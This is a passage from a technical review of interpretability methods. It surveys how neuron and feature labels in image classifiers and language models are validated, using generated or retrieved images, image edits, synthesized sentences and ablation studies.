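INVERT picks the label with the highest AUC on real images, so it has an advantage on this measure. MILAN's scores are close to chance, but the image generator may be partly responsible, because MILAN's labels include "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which are very hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good label should be understandable anyway. That is reasonable for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", which could be an accurate label. They also find that scores fall in earlier layers, where neurons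 tend to respond to simple patterns, but this too could be due to worse generated images rather than worse labels.

CoSy's scores also don't penalize labels that are too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all dogs, and 10% of the control photographs show dogs. Pictures generated from the correct label "dog" beat the 90% of photographs without dogs and tie on average with the rest, so the AUC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The label "golden retriever" also gets 0.95, since every golden retriever is a dog. A label that is too broad scores lower. If half the pictures generated from "animal" show dogs, the AUC drops to about 0.70. Rating a neuron's top images has the opposite weakness because it can give "animal" a perfect score, so the two tests complement each other.

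The evaluation in *LINE* shows that a neuron can respond strongly to nearly every picture generated from its label even when the label explains very little of its activity on ordinary photographs. LINE is a labelling method that itself uses generated images. Its labels for 100 neurons in each of six networks had an average AUC of 0.95 on generated images, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. But across the whole range of activations, the correlation between the neurons' activations and how well each photograph matched the label was only about 0.05 for LINE and 0.02 for the other two. An image-and-text model judged the matches, which probably lowers the correlations somewhat.

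### Newly retrieved images

Real photographs don't have the quirks of generated images. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) preferred them for describing neurons because synthetic examples often fall outside the range of a network's training data. However, finding photographs that fit an arbitrary label is difficult.

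Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, tested neuron labels on images found with a search engine. They trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied a layer of 64 neurons. For each neuron, they compared images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum with images that activated it to less than 20%. A reasoning program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for the label that best separated the two groups. They entered each label into Google Images, ran the network on the results, and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of its images activated the neuron.

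| Label | Fit to original images | New images for this label that activate the neuron | Images for other labels that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| mountain, bushes | 0.995 | 87.0% | 25.0% |
| building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| dishcloth, toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| plank, casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

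The last two rows show most clearly why labels should be tested on new inputs. Both labels separated the original images almost perfectly, but new images for "dishcloth, toaster" activated its neuron less often than images for other labels did. In all, 20 labels passed. Passing depended only on how a neuron responded to images for its own label, so "central reservation" passed even though its neuron activated on 85% of pictures found with other search terms. On a further set of held-out images, 19 of the 20 neurons, all but the one labeled "building", activated significantly more for their own label.

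The pass mark is also looser than it appears. Dalal and colleagues state that an image counts only if it takes the neuron to 80% of its maximum, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. They report that 91% of 47 held-out crosswalk images did so, but that the average activation over those images was 4.17. These figures are inconsistent, because the average would be at least 7.9 if 91% of the images had reached 8.72. In their results, the median activation on other labels' images is zero exactly when fewer than half of those images count as activating, which suggests that the percentages include any activation above zero. If so, "confirmed" means that most images of the concept produce at least some response.

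The retrieved crosswalk images that failed to activate the neuron were mostly computer graphics, and one showed mainly sky and a sign. These failures may reflect the style of the images more than an error in the label. The images that wrongly activated the neuron came from searches such as "central reservation" and "fire hydrant", and Dalal and colleagues suggest that the neuron may also respond to other parts of a road. Editing a photograph to remove the crosswalk but keep the road would test this directly.

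### Removing the object from a photograph

*LINE* instructed an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from Places365 photographs that strongly activated a neuron in ResNet50, then ran the network on the edited photographs. Removing a volcano reduced the "volcano" neuron's activation to near zero, and removing a steam train did the same for the "steam train" neuron. A third neuron, labelled "barometer", became less active when the barometer disappeared or changed.

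The results are promising, but they are individual examples, with no overall success rate. The editing model sometimes left the object in place, as in two of the photographs for neuron 168, and sometimes altered unrelated parts of the scene. For neuron 489, the edits mostly worked, but one of six photographs activated the neuron more after the removal. Someone has to inspect every edited picture to tell a failed edit from a wrong label.

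Artefacts can also make a wrong label look right. The editing model sometimes returned a picture with a different resolution from the original, and the experimenters found that this alone could lower activations. The original photographs also produce very high activations, so almost any disturbance is more likely to lower the activation than to raise it. One control would be to remove another object of about the same size from the same photograph. If deleting a parked car reduced the "volcano" neuron's activation as much as deleting the volcano, the drop would not be evidence for the label.

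### Labels that come from experiments

Some methods run these experiments before choosing a label. In LINE, a language model proposes a concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The language model then proposes another concept based on the scores so far, and the process usually runs for ten rounds.

For one ResNet50 neuron, the best starting labels were "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. The language model then tried "flat surface", which scored 0.11, and "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. Later proposals such as "iron" and "heavy bar" scored much lower. The loop never returned to pool tables, although the neuron may respond to both pool tables and weightlifting. The language model also proposed "weighted axis", but the generator did not draw it properly, so its low score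 of 0.16 is hard to interpret.

MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a language model much more freedom. The model acts as an agent, choosing its own next steps and running them as code. According to a version of its instructions in *AnyBottle* (2026), the agent can look at the photographs that most activate a neuron, generate new pictures, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's activation on any of them. It should test one to three prompts or edits at a time and revise its hypothesis after each result. If it hasn't reached a conclusion after 25 rounds, it receives a final prompt to give one.

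This lets MAIA test a hypothesis that a fixed procedure would miss. For the "volcano" neuron, it could generate a snowy mountain, then add smoke above it, then change the sky. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a successor that uses such edits to make controlled pairs of images.

So far the extra freedom hasn't produced clearly better labels. In the large human-rating study covered earlier, MAIA did no better than simpler methods. The agent is also somewhat unreliable. *Beyond Top Activations* ran it with GPT-4o, and about 10 neurons in ResNet50 and 20 in a vision transformer got no label on the first attempt. The paper also tried open models, which failed to write working code or lost track of the images in a long prompt.

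A label found by such a search needs a separate test, because confirming it with more pictures from the same generator partly repeats the measurement used to choose it. LINE and CoSy both used the generator SDXL. When LINE's search used another generator, FLUX, the average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, which was still above the competing methods, and the correlation with activations on real photographs hardly changed. The search loop helped less on photographs than on generated pictures. Compared with taking the best starting label, it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047.

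### Sentences written from the label

Text is easier to synthesize than images because a language model can place a chosen word in a sentence without leaving visual artefacts. Huang and colleagues used synthesized text to audit OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each label and for a sentence containing each one. They then checked whether the neuron's activation rose above zero on those words. To measure recall, they used existing text, because nobody can write sentences that cover everything a neuron might respond to. They searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the label. They checked the test material by hand, found more than 95% of it valid, and removed the mistakes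 and ambiguous cases.

Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels contained information. But over a third of the sentences that fit a label didn't activate its neuron, and half of the words that activated the neuron didn't fit the label.

| Label | Active, as the label predicts | Silent, though the label fits | Active, though the label doesn't fit |
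|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | a music class every Wednesday | Thursday as a day for groceries | a sentence about Philadelphia |
| the word "most" and comparisons | "most people" | "the most talented artist" | a sentence about palpable hostility |
| names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a software engineer writing code |

All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and within that range the scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1. This suggests that, above 0.8, a higher simulation score is no reason to trust a label more. Simulation scores may still be useful across all neurons, because such a narrow range can hide a real relationship.

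Some of the errors come from the wording of the labels. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear which foods a label such as "pizza and related food items" covers. Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, leave less room for interpretation, and their precision was 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. The threshold also makes recall a strict measure, because a very faint activation counts as much as a strong one.

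Huang and colleagues found the clearest failure, which vague wording can't explain, by editing sentences. One neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote sentences that fit the label, such as one about a pandemic having a negligible impact on the economy, and then replaced only the adjective with its opposite, changing "negligible" to "drastic". The neuron's activations had a similar distribution on both versions, so it apparently responds to descriptions of how large a change is, whether small or large. The original label would have passed a test that compared sentences about minor changes with unrelated sentences.

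In most of the 100 labels with recall errors, the extra inputs were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent group of their own. At least six involved opposites, including a "below" neuron that also activated on "above". Huang and colleagues also describe a neuron labelled "days of the week" that activates on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow "on", but doesn't activate on days that don't follow "on". The label mentions only the day, but the neuron seems to depend just as much on the phrase it appears in.

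Other researchers have built similar tests for sparse-autoencoder features, with different criteria for success. *SAGE* (2025) measures the share of sentences written to fit the label that take a feature above half of its highest known activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passes if the fitting sentences have the higher average activation. If one fitting sentence takes the feature above SAGE's threshold and the other nine sentences don't activate it at all, the label passes their test but scores only 0.2 on SAGE's measure.

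The instructions to the sentence writer also affect how hard the test is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask for literal examples that contain words from the label and are very likely to activate the feature, which avoids the borderline cases where labels tend to fail. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instructs the writer to use varied subjects and different versions of the pattern, which should make the test harder.

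For *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), researchers gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. In early trials, adding the feature's automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers suspected that some labels were too general and imprecise, and they left labels out of the main study. Their final method therefore measures how consistently a feature responds to similar texts, and a good result is not evidence that the label is correct.

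### Activating "dead" features

Synthesized text can also provide evidence about units when ordinary text provides none. Some sparse-autoencoder features, called dead features, never activate on the text that researchers use to label them. In some autoencoders for Gemma 2, up to 29% of the features are dead. The usual labelling method can't describe them because they have no top-activating inputs.

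Gur-Arieh and colleagues instead derived labels from the features' effects on output. One method uses the model's output weights to calculate which tokens a feature's direction promotes or suppresses. The other clamps the feature to a high value and records which tokens' logits change most. From these tokens they produced about 1,600 prompts for each of 1,850 dead features. A language model wrote 150 of these as sentences based on the labels, and the rest were random combinations of the tokens.

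Among the supposedly dead features, 62% of those from the residual stream and 9.1% of those from MLP layers activated on at least one prompt. For example, a feature labeled as relating to gaming, players and game mechanics activated on a line about player agency and branching narratives. Many supposedly dead features therefore respond to inputs that the original text collection didn't contain.

The result is weaker as a test of the labels. A feature counted as revived after a single success in about 1,600 attempts, and sentences written from the labels produced only 12% of the revivals. In 73% of cases, the successful prompt was only the start-of-text marker and one token. Such a short prompt is very unlike ordinary text, and some features may have reacted to that difference rather than to the token's meaning. Running the same number of prompts built from randomly chosen tokens would show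 how much the features' output effects helped find the right inputs.

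## Removing a labelled unit from an image classifier

To test the necessity claim, the experimenter removes the unit and keeps the photographs unchanged. Image classifiers suit this test because harm is easy to measure as a drop in the share of pictures classified correctly. In 2018 two research groups used this measure and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about units with clear meanings. The main difference was that one group averaged accuracy over all classes, the categories the classifier can choose from, while the other measured accuracy for each class separately.

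### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to a network than other units do. They gave each unit a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on the other classes scores 0.5.

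Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The results for a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet were similar. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods for understanding networks through highly selective units "may be misleading".

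This conclusion does not apply directly to labels, because a unit can have a correct label and a low selectivity index. A unit that detects wheels should respond to cars, buses and bicycles, so no single class would stand out. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features such as wheels, and that their results might not extend to selectivity for such features.

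### The "bed" unit

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran similar ablations but recorded the accuracy of each class. Their main example uses AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in conv5, its last convolutional layer, activates on beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

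These figures are compatible because each class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies. The loss on youth hostels lowers that average by

23 / 365 ≈ 0.06 percentage points

and the loss on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. Together they account for roughly half of the overall fall, and the rest is the net result of changes in the other classes, a few of which improved slightly. Even if a unit's removal took a class from 100% to zero, the average would fall by only 0.27 points. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor way to find units that matter to one or two classes.

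Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing any one unit barely changes overall accuracy. In the three AlexNet layers they plotted, the fall was always below one point. But for more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a unit that activates on waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs.

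They also removed several units in sequence, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random sets of the same size had a negligible effect. The researchers don't rule out that they chose the units and measured the drop in accuracy on the same images. If they did, chance variation would exaggerate the difference between the chosen and random sets.

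*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later study by some of the same researchers, avoided that problem by ranking units by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on training images, then measuring the effect of removing them on held-out images. It used VGG-16, a larger convolutional network trained on the same kinds of place, and tested how well the network could tell one class from all the others, where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, removing the four most important of 512 units lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Keeping only those 20 units and removing the other 492 left accuracy at 77.7%. Across all 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 units lowered average accuracy to 53.0%.

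Removing the 20 ski-resort units lowered average accuracy across all 365 scene classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, but the effect was less specific to ski resorts than this small drop suggests. A fall of 0.7 points in the average means a total loss of about 256 points across the classes, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them. Most of the loss therefore fell on other classes, though it was thinly spread, as would be expected if other scenes also depend on some of these units.

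The four units most important for classifying ski resorts activate on snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues found the important units first and looked at their labels afterwards. Their result therefore shows that units important for ski resorts can have sensible labels, but not how often a unit labelled "snow" is important for ski resorts.

### Which units do the most damage

Zhou and colleagues also looked for properties that predict how much damage removing a unit does. Units with higher class selectivity tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class that suffered most. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. Zhou and colleagues also measured how well the region of a picture that activates a unit matches the region that shows a concept, such as a bed. A good match predicted more damage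 to the worst-hit class, but less strongly than class selectivity did. They suggest that units for recognisable concepts contribute to many classes.

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018), two of whose authors worked on the original study, describes the relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it to the worst-hit class as significant but fairly weak. The absolute correlation was about 0.22, so selectivity would account for only about 5% of the variation between units. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many others were unimportant.

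Part of the disagreement may come from comparing units in different layers. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed growing numbers of units from small fully connected networks in order of selectivity. Selectivity predicted importance poorly across a whole network, but within a single layer the more selective units tended to matter more, at least in networks that replace negative values with zero. Selectivity generally rises with depth, while Morcos and colleagues found that removing units from early layers does more damage, so combining the layers can hide a relationship that exists within each one. This can't fully explain the original result, since Morcos and colleagues found no relationship within the later layers of their convolutional networks. But they removed one unit at a time, which Amjad and colleagues argue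 often misses the importance of units that duplicate one another.

### Chance and the worst-hit class

The drop in the worst-hit class has a statistical problem, because the largest of 365 measurements will look impressive even if all of them are noise. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 10% of each class's images, with as many changes for the better as for the worse. The unit then has no real effect on the accuracy of any class. Zhou and colleagues report 200 test images per class, so the measured change in a class has a standard deviation of

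√(0.10 / 200) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

The largest of 365 such chance drops will typically be about three standard deviations, or 6 to 7 points. It would be about 9 points with 100 validation images per class, the number Bau and colleagues give for Places365. On these assumptions, a 10-point drop in some class is weak evidence that a unit matters to that class. Drops of 23 and 50 points are much too large to explain by chance, since even the largest chance drop among all 93,440 pairs of a conv5 unit and a class would be only about 10 to 14 points.

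Zhou and colleagues also ran a control that addresses much of this problem. They removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found the worst-hit class for each one. Each drop was again the largest among 365 classes, but these drops were smaller than those from removing single units. This is good evidence that many units specialise in particular classes.

Zhou and colleagues identified the worst-hit class only after removing each unit, so a match between that class and the unit's label is not evidence that the label is correct. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit activates on trade signs against a white background. Removing it did the most damage to the classification of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. All three often carry lettering, but few people would have named pop bottles in advance. The researchers presented this unit, the bed unit and the waterfall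 unit as illustrations, so the close match between their labels and the damaged classes may not be typical. Leavitt and Morcos (2021), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that the damaged class in Zhou and colleagues' study was not always the one the unit was selective for.

In a fair test of a label, the experimenter has to name the classes before removing the unit. For "bed", the experimenter might list bedroom, youth hostel, hotel room and two others, then measure the average drop over those five. With 200 images in each class, the chance variation assumed above would give this average a standard deviation of only 1 point, and the experimenter would not need to allow for picking the worst of 365 classes. The experimenter would then compare the drop with the change in the other 360 classes, and with the drop in the same five classes after removing other units from the layer.

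In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) proposed a similar test. If single neurons that respond to curves are necessary, removing one should lower accuracy on images of round objects in proportion to how selective the neuron is for curves. They also proposed removing a direction that represents curves across several neurons. If this lowered accuracy more, it would suggest that the network relies more on the combination than on any single neuron.

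Zhou and colleagues came closest to such a test when they tried to predict which class would be hit worst by removing a unit. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting points. Using the conv5 units of three copies, they trained a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit class from how well the unit matched each of 1,198 visual concepts. On the other two copies, the classifier was right for 38.7% of units, compared with 0.3% for picking one of the 365 classes at random. Predictions based on the classes that activated each unit did about as well, at 38.1% and 38.3%. The two test copies have 512 conv5 units in total, so the best and worst of these scores differ by only three units.

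This shows that the concepts a unit responds to help predict what its removal will damage. The prediction was still wrong for most units, though noise in the choice of worst-hit class probably caused some of the errors. The classifier also had more information than a person reading a label, since it used a full set of 1,198 scores and had learned from other ablations which concepts matter to which classes.

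### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2021) raise a more basic objection to ablation. If removing a unit from a trained network hurts performance, that doesn't show that a network has to develop such a unit to do the task well, because the rest of this network developed with the unit present.

They tested whether networks need selective units by changing the training. A classifier normally learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its errors. They added a term for selectivity:

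loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. The researchers trained 20 copies of the network at each value of α, and applied the penalty or reward to every hidden layer but not to the output.

| Network and images | Cut in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | up 2 points |
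| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | about 3 times | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times | down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times | down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. In ResNet18 the fall was significant at even the smallest reward they tried.

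The penalty might have moved selectivity out of single units and into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. The highest selectivity they could find fell as the penalty grew, so it had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum hardly changed, so classes may remain easy to separate close to the output even when no single unit is selective for one class.

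These experiments show that a network can classify images well with units that are much less selective. They are consistent with the result for the bed unit, because the claim that the unit was necessary is about one trained network. That particular AlexNet recognised fewer youth hostels without its bed unit, even if another network could learn to recognise them without having one. But the experiments rule out the broader conclusion that a network must develop a single "bed" unit to recognise bedrooms.

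Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that the effect of removing class-selective units also depends on the layer and the stage of training. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet and removed growing numbers of units from one group of layers at a time. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in the early and middle groups, but more in the last group. The bed unit and most of the other examples come from late layers, so they provide little evidence about how reliable labels are earlier in a network.

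In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first few passes through the training data and then fell. A strong penalty on selectivity in these layers impaired learning if applied from the start, but had little effect if it began after the first pass. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in a finished network are left over from early training. If they are right, a label could accurately describe what a unit in these layers responds to, even though the network no longer depends on that response.

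### Removing units by their written labels

Most of the work so far scored units against classes or a fixed list of concepts. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, removed units labelled with written descriptions. One unit in a last convolutional layer had the label "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and removing it lowered accuracy on guacamole by 84%. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if the figure means percentage points, the network classified 42 fewer guacamole images correctly. That drop alone would lower accuracy across all 1,000 classes by only 0.08 points.

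The drop is far too large to be chance, and the label clearly matches the affected class. However, the labelling method makes such a match more likely. Zhao and colleagues built their list of possible labels by prompting a GPT model for the distinguishing features of each class. The avocado phrase almost certainly came from a prompt about guacamole, so the label was close to a paraphrase of the class name. An image-and-text model still had to select the phrase using the pictures that activated the unit, and it selected well. But this unit is only an illustration, because Zhao and colleagues plotted the largest class drop for many other units without testing how often the label named the affected class.

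*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) gives a similar example, a ResNet-50 neuron that responds mainly to cats' eyes. Removing it reduced accuracy mainly on cat classes. Because several classes share the labelled part, damage to the whole group is more informative than damage to one class that the label nearly names. However, this example also covers only a single illustrated neuron.

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used the labelling method MILAN to describe every neuron in a ResNet18, then removed neurons in an order based only on the wording of their labels. Removing the neurons whose labels had the most adjectives or prepositions first reduced accuracy faster than removing neurons at random. Starting with neurons whose labels combined very different words, as in "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced it more slowly.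 But adjectives were most common in the labels of early layers, which Morcos and colleagues had found to be more sensitive to ablation, so the order may partly reflect depth. The experiment also doesn't test whether the labels are accurate, since it doesn't check whether removing a neuron labelled as responding to red objects affects how the network classifies them.

Their experiment on text does test the content of the labels. They trained a ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. In the test images, the written name was random and usually wrong. The network had learned to use the writing, and its accuracy was 58.8% on these images, against 69.9% on images without misleading text. If the labels were right, removing the neurons labelled as text detectors should improve accuracy on the misleading images.

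MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues removed each of the 300 on its own to measure its effect on ordinary validation images, then removed them cumulatively, starting with those that mattered least. After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points, which is 44% of the gap between the two test conditions. They used the misleading images to decide when to stop, which favours a larger gain. When they decided without those images, the gain was still 3.1 points. When they applied the same ordering to all the neurons, regardless of label, the gain was less than 1 point.

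This is stronger evidence than the avocado example because the researchers selected the neurons by their labels, looked for a specific improvement, and compared the result with the same procedure without labels. It supports the labels as a group but not each one, since the 13 neurons were a small and unusual part of the 300. It also covers only one network, trained to have an obvious flaw. A closer control would apply the same sorting to many random sets of 300 neurons without text labels, matched by layer. The result is still notable because MILAN's labels for hidden neurons scored close to chance in CoSy's tests with generated images. Labels that are unreliable individually may still be accurate enough to find a useful group of neurons when the concept is as broad as text.

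## Removing labelled neurons from a language model

An image classifier has a fixed list of categories, so an experimenter who removes a "bed" unit can check how well the classifier still recognizes bedrooms. A language model instead produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the experimenter first has to turn a label such as "plural nouns" into a prediction about some of those scores.

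### Choosing a measure

The opening "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" and not "has". If a neuron represents plural subjects, removing it should shrink the gap between two next-word scores:

gap = score of "have" − score of "has"

The two verb forms differ only in number, so damage that lowers both scores equally leaves the gap between them unchanged. Accuracy, the share of sentences in which the right verb has the higher score, is easier to interpret but less sensitive. If an ablation cuts a gap from 5 to 3, the model has lost 40% of its preference for the right verb, but accuracy stays the same.

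Some labels, such as "storytelling", don't suggest a pair of words to compare. For these, researchers use the loss on text that matches the label. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Removing a "storytelling" neuron should raise the loss more on stories than on instruction manuals.

### Units for singular and plural subjects

One of the clearest cases where an ablation supports a neuron's label comes from an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. Earlier work had found single units that seemed to track a concept, such as sentiment. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took a model with two layers of 650 units, set each unit to zero in turn, and measured how often the model preferred the right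 verb form in constructed sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | small change | small change |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | small change | 82% |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | small change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small change | 54.2% |
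| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small change |

(A small change is a fall of less than 10%.)

Only the removal of unit 776 or unit 988 consistently brought accuracy down to about chance on the hardest sentences. Lakretz and colleagues named 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit. General damage to the model can't explain the pattern, because each removal lowered accuracy for one grammatical number and had little effect on the other.

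The names were chosen after the ablation results were known, so those results can't also count as an independent test of them. But the units' weights and activity support the names. Each unit's outgoing weights push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. Each unit also stores the subject's number and keeps it through the next noun until the verb is due. "Plural" is therefore too broad a label for unit 776, which keeps the subject's number even when a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb.

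The result depended on the choice of sentences. On a test set taken from natural text, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular unit, unit 988, made little difference. Someone who ran only this test could have concluded that the model hardly used unit 988.

Removing either long-range unit had little effect on easy sentences such as "the boy greets", because other units track whether the most recent noun is singular or plural, which is enough when that noun is the subject. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten such units. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten, and the same was true when they also removed the two long-range units.

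They also found a unit, 1150, whose activity rises between a subject and its verb and drops just afterwards. Its connections to the two number units are unusually strong and appear to control when those units store a new value. Removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, but removing it together with the other units that best predicted grammatical structure significantly reduced accuracy on most tasks with an intervening noun. A unit's role can therefore be well supported even if removing that unit alone doesn't have a large effect.

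### Different replacement values

Zero, mean and resample ablation can give different answers about the same neuron. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put them on one scale. They used pairs of prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false and differ only in the fact that the statement asserts. Let m be the average of a neuron's activations on the two prompts, and let Δ be its activation on the other prompt minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value v gives a dose of

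λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between the two prompts, and −1 gives the neuron the activation it had on the other prompt.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, and its average activation over the whole dataset is 5.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
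|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Dataset mean | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from another true statement | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Value from another false statement | 4 | −1 | 1 |

Setting this neuron to zero sends a strong "false" signal on both prompts rather than removing its signal, so the model might get every true statement wrong while doing better than before on false ones. Resampling the neuron's activation from a statement of the same kind changes nothing, and an experimenter who didn't check the source could mistake that for evidence that the neuron is unimportant.

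Mean ablation works well in this example only because the dataset mean lies halfway between the two activations. For another pair, with activations of 6 and 5.6, the same replacement value of 5 gives a dose of −4 on the true statement. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1 on some pairs. Calculating the doses before running an ablation would show whether the ablation is likely to remove the signal, reverse it or leave it unchanged.

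### What self-repair may be

*The Hydra Effect* described self-repair in whole layers, and other researchers found individual attention heads and neurons whose contributions rose after an ablation. The most systematic of these studies concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues propose that much of the apparent repair comes from components that were already partly cancelling the effect of the ablated one. Suppose that one neuron adds 4 to the gap between "true" and "false", and that a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1. Removing the first neuron takes away both effects, so the gap falls by only 3. An experimenter who expected a fall of 4 would see a repair of 1, although no component became active to compensate.

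To test this, they used true/false questions in four language models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In each model, giving one or two "core" neurons the activations they had on the opposite statement removed just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then looked at components whose outgoing weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsehood. These included neurons and other directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks. For each one, they measured its contribution E to the right answer at several doses of the core, and fitted a line:

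E = b + γλ

Here b is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is the strength of the response to that signal. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core more as the core's signal grows. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted contributions at doses left out of the fit, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 in the four models. A component that stayed inactive until the core failed should have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise.

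A label can correctly describe a neuron's output without predicting the effect of removing the neuron. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B strongly suppresses "false" and its variants, so its output weights suggest an obvious label. In the intact model, it worked against the right answer on both true and false statements, by about 5.7 logits in total. This fell to about 1.0 when the core had the value it takes for the opposite statement. The neuron supported the right answer only when the core was pushed outside its normal range. Someone who knew which words the neuron affects, but expected it to help the model judge statements, would have predicted the wrong sign for the effect of removing it.

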